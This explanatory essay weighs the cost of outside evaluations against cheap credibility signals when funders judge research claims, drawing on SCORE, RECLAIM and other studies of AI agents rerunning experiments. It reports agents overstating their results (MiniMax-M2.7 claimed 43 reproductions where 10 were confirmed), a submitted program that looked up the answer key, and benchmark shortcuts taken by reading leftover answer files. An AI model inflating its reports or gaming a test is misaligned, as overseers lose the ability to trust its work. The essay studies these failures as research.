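An outside evaluation can catch honest mistakes that cheap signals miss, but it costs money. Sceptics think funders should buy more evaluations and stop looking for cheap signals. Their case grew stronger in 2026, when SCORE's researchers found that different measures of credibility hardly predict one another and AI agents made it much cheaper to rerun an experiment.

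### The evidence against shortcuts

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) combined SCORE's results for a random sample of social science claims. It first compared reproduction, robustness and replication checks. The correlations between pairs of checks were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that one check doesn't help predict the other. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong, because the researchers chose claims for robustness testing partly based on whether those claims had already been reproduced successfully.

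Human and machine forecasts of replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with the actual results (range −0.10 to 0.47). Other possible indicators of credibility did worse. Their median absolute correlation with the three checks was 0.08, although one reached 0.55.

A paper's field was no guide either. Education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). These estimates are rough, and education's true replication rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 86%. The Center for Open Science concludes that there are unlikely to be broadly applicable shortcuts for establishing whether a finding is valid.

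These correlations are easier to judge as likelihood ratios. Suppose that half of all claims hold up and that a yes-or-no signal is equally accurate on sound and unsound ones. A correlation of 0.23 then means the signal is right 61.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. A favorable signal would raise a claim's chance of holding up from 15% to 22%. With a correlation of 0.08, the signal is right 54% of the time and would raise the chance from 15% to only 17%.

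The best forecasts are better than the median. SCORE's human forecasters had a typical AUC of 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 if the forecasts follow bell curves. The median is probably low because it includes the machine forecasts, which were inconsistent. A single replication can also fail by chance, which lowers any forecast's correlation with the result.

The sceptics' evidence also weakens the case for testing, because if reproduction hardly predicts replication, a rerun is only a weak signal of whether a claim holds on new data. Testers also disagree. In SCORE's robustness study, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, though 74% reached the same conclusion, according to the Center for Open Science. A funder therefore has to choose a test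 that matches the claim, and may need more than one tester.

### How good agents are at rerunning experiments

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced CORE-Bench, the first widely used measure of this skill, in 2024. An agent receives a paper's code and data, and must get the code running and answer questions about the output. The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that one agent now solves all 39 tasks in a corrected version and several others miss only one.

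This success is weak evidence about new claims because CORE-Bench consists of projects already known to run, as Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. Nadgir and colleagues also found that 20 of the original tasks had a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file left in the release.

PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) is much harder. Agents must replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code, and a judge grades them against detailed checklists written with those authors. Agents still struggle with newer tests of this kind. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave several agents an hour on one GPU to replicate each paper. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but every agent scored lower on more recent papers, and papers on language processing and large language models, where bold claims are now most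 common, were the hardest. 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the best agent on PaperBenchX, fully reproduced only 13 of 93 papers. The article's examples are physics simulations, so the result may not apply to machine learning.

### The RECLAIM test

RECLAIM, from September 2026, gives the best picture of what a cheap rerun of a machine learning paper can do, because the papers it covers vary in what their authors released. Salunkhe and colleagues started from 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers, checked 200 by hand and kept 100. Of these, 34 came with code, data and trained weights. Another 33 lacked the weights, so an agent had to train the model. The last 33 had no code, so the agent had to write it from the paper's description.

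Before any agent started, the researchers chose one result for it to reproduce, from the cheapest experiment in the paper that still supported the main claim. For example, one paper claimed a better way to adapt models that handle images and text, and the target was 79.42% accuracy on a single set of satellite images. If a paper gave no tolerance, a result within 5% of the reported value counted as a match, which here meant anything from about 75.4% to 83.4%. A result could therefore count as a match even if it showed none of a claimed 3-point improvement.

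Each paper also had a fixed budget of up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. Four agents tried each paper once.

| Agent | Code, data and weights released | No weights | No code | All 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

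Missing weights may not matter. The four agents together reproduced 23% of papers with weights and 22% of those without, and DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 27% could easily be chance with so few papers. Missing code clearly did matter, since the combined rate fell to 10% without it.

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, graded every run by tracing each number back to the experiment that produced it. Three people also graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 score against their grades was 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts that the people agreed with and the share of the people's "reproduced" verdicts that the auditor also gave. The auditor was therefore usually right about what an agent had done, but neither it nor the people reran anything.

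The agents' own reports were much less reliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, listing 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

Most agents stopped long before they ran out of computing time. The average failed run used 29% of its budget. On the 12 papers with the largest budget, the agents made 48 attempts, used 6% of the time available and reproduced one result. Giving them more hours would probably have changed little.

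RECLAIM's average run cost $12.21, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. SAI's median for a complete rerun of an ICML oral was $8,900, but SAI priced every experiment in a paper, while RECLAIM covers one small experiment. Somebody also has to read the agent's logs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the output.

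RECLAIM probably understates what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a newer test for which researchers at Berkeley deleted the key code from 48 computer science papers. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote replacements that beat the original code in 28 of them. But an agent can use any method to beat a score, whereas a reproduction has to use the method in the paper.

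People also reproduce results faster with an agent's help. Nadgir and colleagues had five data scientists reproduce results from 20 papers, and randomly assigned who could use an agent for which paper. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long. The study did not check whether the answers were right, and the five data scientists were co-authors. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams with AI help were better than AI-led teams at assessing whether social science results reproduce, but no better than teams without AI.

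### Why an agent's failure is weak evidence

An agent can fail to reproduce a sound result for many reasons. In RECLAIM, agents ran the right experiment and got a number outside the tolerance in only 76 of their 327 failed attempts. In 63 others, the agent had rewritten the method without checking any part of it against the paper. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in many of the rest it never produced a number. Even the 76 are ambiguous, because no person reran the same experiments on the same machines. The paper may have been wrong, the agent may have made a mistake, or a different seed may have changed the score.

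The software around a model matters too. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the CORE-Bench tasks with one set of tools for running commands and editing files, and 51% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% with each of two sets, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents also couldn't tell which of their answers were right. On average, they estimated a 32% chance of being right when they were right 93% of the time, and they were no more confident on the tasks they got right than on those they got wrong.

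An agent's failure to reproduce a result should change a funder's mind only a little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of a set of reported results are correct, and that an agent reproduces 45% of the correct ones and 5% of the others. A success raises the chance that a result is correct from 50% to 90%, but a failure lowers it only to 37%. If the authors released no code and the agent reproduces just 20% of the correct results and 2% of the others, a failure lowers the chance only from 50% to 45%.

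Repeating the attempt helps if the agents make different mistakes. If an agent succeeds on 45% of claims that hold up and 5% of claims that don't, four independent failures would lower the chance that a claim holds up from 50% to 10%. But agents built on similar models tend to fail in similar ways, so four failures would usually lower it less. A single success can be wrong too, since independent teams in the ICML challenge reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

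### Agents checking one another

A much larger experiment shows what agents do well as checkers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a November study led by alphaXiv researchers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories each wrote a study with code and data, mostly on small language models. The agents also reviewed one another's work, and those from one laboratory founded a journal.

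Agents that read or ran code were good checkers. While the journal's referees were offline for lack of credit, its agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key. Another agent then audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

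Agents that read only the text were nearly useless for separating good drafts from bad ones, though they cost less than four cents a review. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors now disclosed the limitation. In the editor's words, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The two rates give the objection a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

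Referees' objections were more useful once someone had tested them. A guest editor turned 276 of the objections into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major objections overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. A funder could also use text-only reviews as a list of things to test.

The agents often misread what they found. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and one plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance. If such an agent can't reproduce a claim, it may well report that the claim is false.

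### When screening pays

A funder has to decide how many claims to test and whether to use a cheap signal to choose them. This illustrative calculation uses 100 bold claims, 15 of them sound, and the signal from the opening example, which is correct for 70% of sound claims and 70% of unsound ones. It assumes for now that a test costs $8,900 and always gives the right answer.

| | Test every claim | Test only claims with the signal |
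|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 100 | 36 |
| Cost | $890,000 | $320,400 |
| Sound claims found | 15 | 10.5 |
| Cost per sound claim found | $59,300 | $30,500 |

Screening saves $569,600 but misses 4.5 sound claims, or about $127,000 saved for each one missed. It is therefore worthwhile only if the funder values finding a sound claim at less than that. A company choosing the design of its next large model would usually value one far more, and should test everything. A small foundation looking for a project to support might value one at less than $127,000, in which case it should screen.

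The same answer comes from looking at one claim at a time. A test is worth buying if

chance that the claim is sound × value of finding a sound claim > cost of the test.

A claim with the signal has a 29% chance of being sound, so testing it pays if a sound claim is worth more than $30,500. A claim without the signal has a 7% chance, so testing it pays only if a sound claim is worth more than $127,000. The signal changes the funder's decision only if the value of a sound claim lies between these two figures, because below $30,500 no claim is worth testing and above $127,000 every claim is.

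The range shrinks quickly for weaker signals. These are the results for signals as accurate as the SCORE correlations imply:

| Signal | Chance of being sound with it, and without it | Values at which it changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 29%, 7% | $30,500 to $127,000 |
| Right 61.5% of the time (SCORE's median forecast) | 22%, 10% | $40,500 to $89,500 |
| Right 54% of the time (SCORE's median for other indicators) | 17%, 13% | $52,000 to $68,000 |

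The sceptics are right that a typical signal seldom matters to a funder who can afford to test every claim, but most funders can't. A funder with a fixed budget of $320,400 can test 36 claims, however valuable the sound ones are. It would find 5.4 sound claims on average if it chose the 36 at random, and 10.5 if it used the 70% signal. Even the weakest signal in the table would raise the average to 6.2, and it takes only a few minutes per claim to check.

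Testing a bold claim probably costs more than $8,900. That price covers rerunning the original experiments, but a fair comparison also requires tuning the baseline. If tuning doubled the cost, all the thresholds above would double too.

Tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test passes 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones, and its errors are unrelated to the signal. If all 100 claims were tested, 12 sound ones and 8.5 unsound ones would pass, so only 59% of the claims that passed would be sound. With screening first, 8.4 sound claims and about 2.6 unsound ones would pass, or 77% sound. Besides saving on tests, screening removes many of the unsound claims that the test would have passed. If backing an unsound claim wastes $50,000, screening is worthwhile as long as a sound claim is worth less than about $241,000, compared with $127,000 for a test that makes no mistakes.

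An agent's rerun could serve as the signal. At RECLAIM's price, trying all 100 claims costs about $1,200. If the agent again reproduces 45% of the sound claims and 5% of the others, 11 claims will pass, and 61% of those will be sound, so a pass is a good reason to look at a claim sooner. But the 89 that fail will include more than half of the sound claims, which makes failure a poor reason to drop a claim. The 5% is too optimistic if the agent only has to match the reported number, because a claim that rests on a badly tuned baseline will pass too.

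### One claim that costs $1 million to test

Some claims cost much more to test. If one of the 100 claims would cost $1 million to rerun, testing everything would cost $1.88 million, more than half of it for that one claim. Without any signal, the $1 million test is worth running only if a sound claim is worth more than $6.7 million. The threshold is $3.4 million if the claim has the 70% signal and $14.2 million if it doesn't. Signals therefore matter most for claims that are expensive to test, provided they work for such claims.

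A smaller experiment is often better than relying on the signal alone or going straight to the full test. Suppose a $50,000 version would pass 90% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones. If a claim has a 15% chance of being sound, it has a 39% chance of passing the small version, and the funder pays for the large one only if it passes. The average cost falls from $1 million to $440,000, and the funder still finds nine out of ten sound claims.

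A test is also worth more when the investment is larger. An investor about to put $29 million into a company, the amount Subquadratic had raised when it launched, might think there is an even chance that the company's main claim is false. If the money would be lost in that case, a decisive test would save $14.5 million on average, so it would be well worth $1 million.

### Deciding what to build on

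A researcher who builds a project on a false claim about a new method usually loses time rather than money. Suppose the project would take 60 working days and a reliable test of the claim takes 3. Testing first saves time on average unless the researcher is already at least 95% sure the claim is true, because a 5% chance of wasting 60 days is an average loss of 3 days. Hardly any quick signal can make anyone that sure of a bold claim, so researchers should nearly always test before they build, and use signals mainly to choose which method to try first.

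The test should be the smallest experiment that could change the researcher's mind. For a claim about one component, that usually means putting the component into a setup the researcher already has and trying the same number of settings for the old and new versions. ARC Prize did something similar when it replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's hierarchy with an ordinary transformer. It helps to write down beforehand how large a gain would justify the project, and to measure how much scores vary between seeds. If the method is supposed to help most in large models, one small run isn't enough, but runs at two model sizes will at least show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

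In RECLAIM's logs, the agent used the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%) and 160 of the 299 failed ones (54%). Agents that had to rebuild part of a method succeeded more often when they checked that part against a number in the paper before starting expensive training. Nadgir and colleagues found that fixing the specific cause of an error worked 95% of the time, while rewriting the code from scratch worked 68% of the time. The gap was about as large on tasks where both approaches were tried, so differences in task difficulty probably don't explain it. Researchers supervising an agent should probably tell it to try repairing the authors' code before replacing it.

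A negative result from this kind of test is enough reason to drop the method from one project, but not to tell other people that the claim is false, because the method may work in a different setup.

A researcher doesn't need a test to ignore a claim whose margin is smaller than the noise, or to adopt a method that takes an afternoon to try and is easy to remove.

### Deciding what to back

Funders have more at stake than researchers reading a paper, and they usually can't run the experiment. Unlike those researchers, though, they can set conditions. The most useful condition is an outside evaluation before they pay most of the money.

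Before the evaluation, the funder and the applicant should agree on the claim, the baseline and the margin that counts as success. The funder should choose the evaluator, unlike in Subquadratic's case, where the company hired the testers itself. The evaluator should run the system on its own machines, because when Reflection 70B was offered through a private server, nobody could tell which model was behind it. The evaluator should also put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the new method, and report every attempt. The funder can pay for the evaluation out of the grant, so that small groups that can't afford it aren't excluded.

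Paying in stages limits the loss when a claim fails. Suppose a funder is considering a $500,000 grant for a claim that carries the 70% signal, so it has a 29% chance of being sound. Paying everything at once wastes $354,000 on average. The funder could instead pay $50,000 for a decisive experiment, which 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones would pass, and release the other $450,000 only after a pass. The average waste then falls to about $67,000, but one sound claim in five fails the experiment and loses its funding. To reduce this loss, the funder could allow a second attempt if the applicant can explain what went wrong and the evaluator reports both results.

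Testing in stages works badly when a small experiment can't settle the question. For example, some advantages are supposed to appear only at a scale that costs millions of dollars to reach. The funder then has to rely on expert forecasts and any trend in the smaller runs, or share the cost of the large run with others who want the answer.

### The risk to unconventional work

A funder who screens for broad testing, tuned baselines and polished releases may end up choosing well-funded groups with safe ideas. Narrow testing can reflect a small budget, so broad testing might be absent from most sound claims by outsiders with unconventional designs. If it appears in 30% of sound unconventional claims and 30% of unsound ones, it doesn't help the funder tell them apart, and screening for it would reject 70% of the sound ones.

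A funder who selected on rigour alone could favour careful studies with few new ideas, and a study of 936 agents gives this worry some indirect support. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers on a 10-point scale, rating them about 2 points higher than matched human papers for rigour and 0.4 points lower for novelty. In continual learning, which concerns models that keep learning without forgetting, 20% of the agents' studies introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of human papers accepted at leading conferences.

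This evidence is weak, though. The judges read only the text, and the same study found text-only judges unreliable. The agents' advantage in the scores came entirely from one laboratory. Conference papers are also a demanding comparison because conferences select for novelty. The evidence also doesn't measure how human applicants fare when a funder screens them.

The triage arithmetic is also a reason to test some unconventional claims that lack the usual signals. If a radically new design would be worth $1 million to the funder, an $8,900 test is worth its cost even if the claim has only a 0.9% chance of being sound. This works only if the test is cheap, so an odd idea that a funder can test on a small model deserves more patience than one that needs a $1 million run.

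A funder can also set aside part of the budget to test randomly chosen claims that lack the signal. In the example, testing 10 of the 64 rejected claims would cost $89,000 and find 0.7 sound ones on average. That is a poor short-term return, but a funder who tests only the claims that pass the screen will never learn how many sound ones it rejects. Ten tests are too few to estimate that number well, so several funders would have to pool their results.
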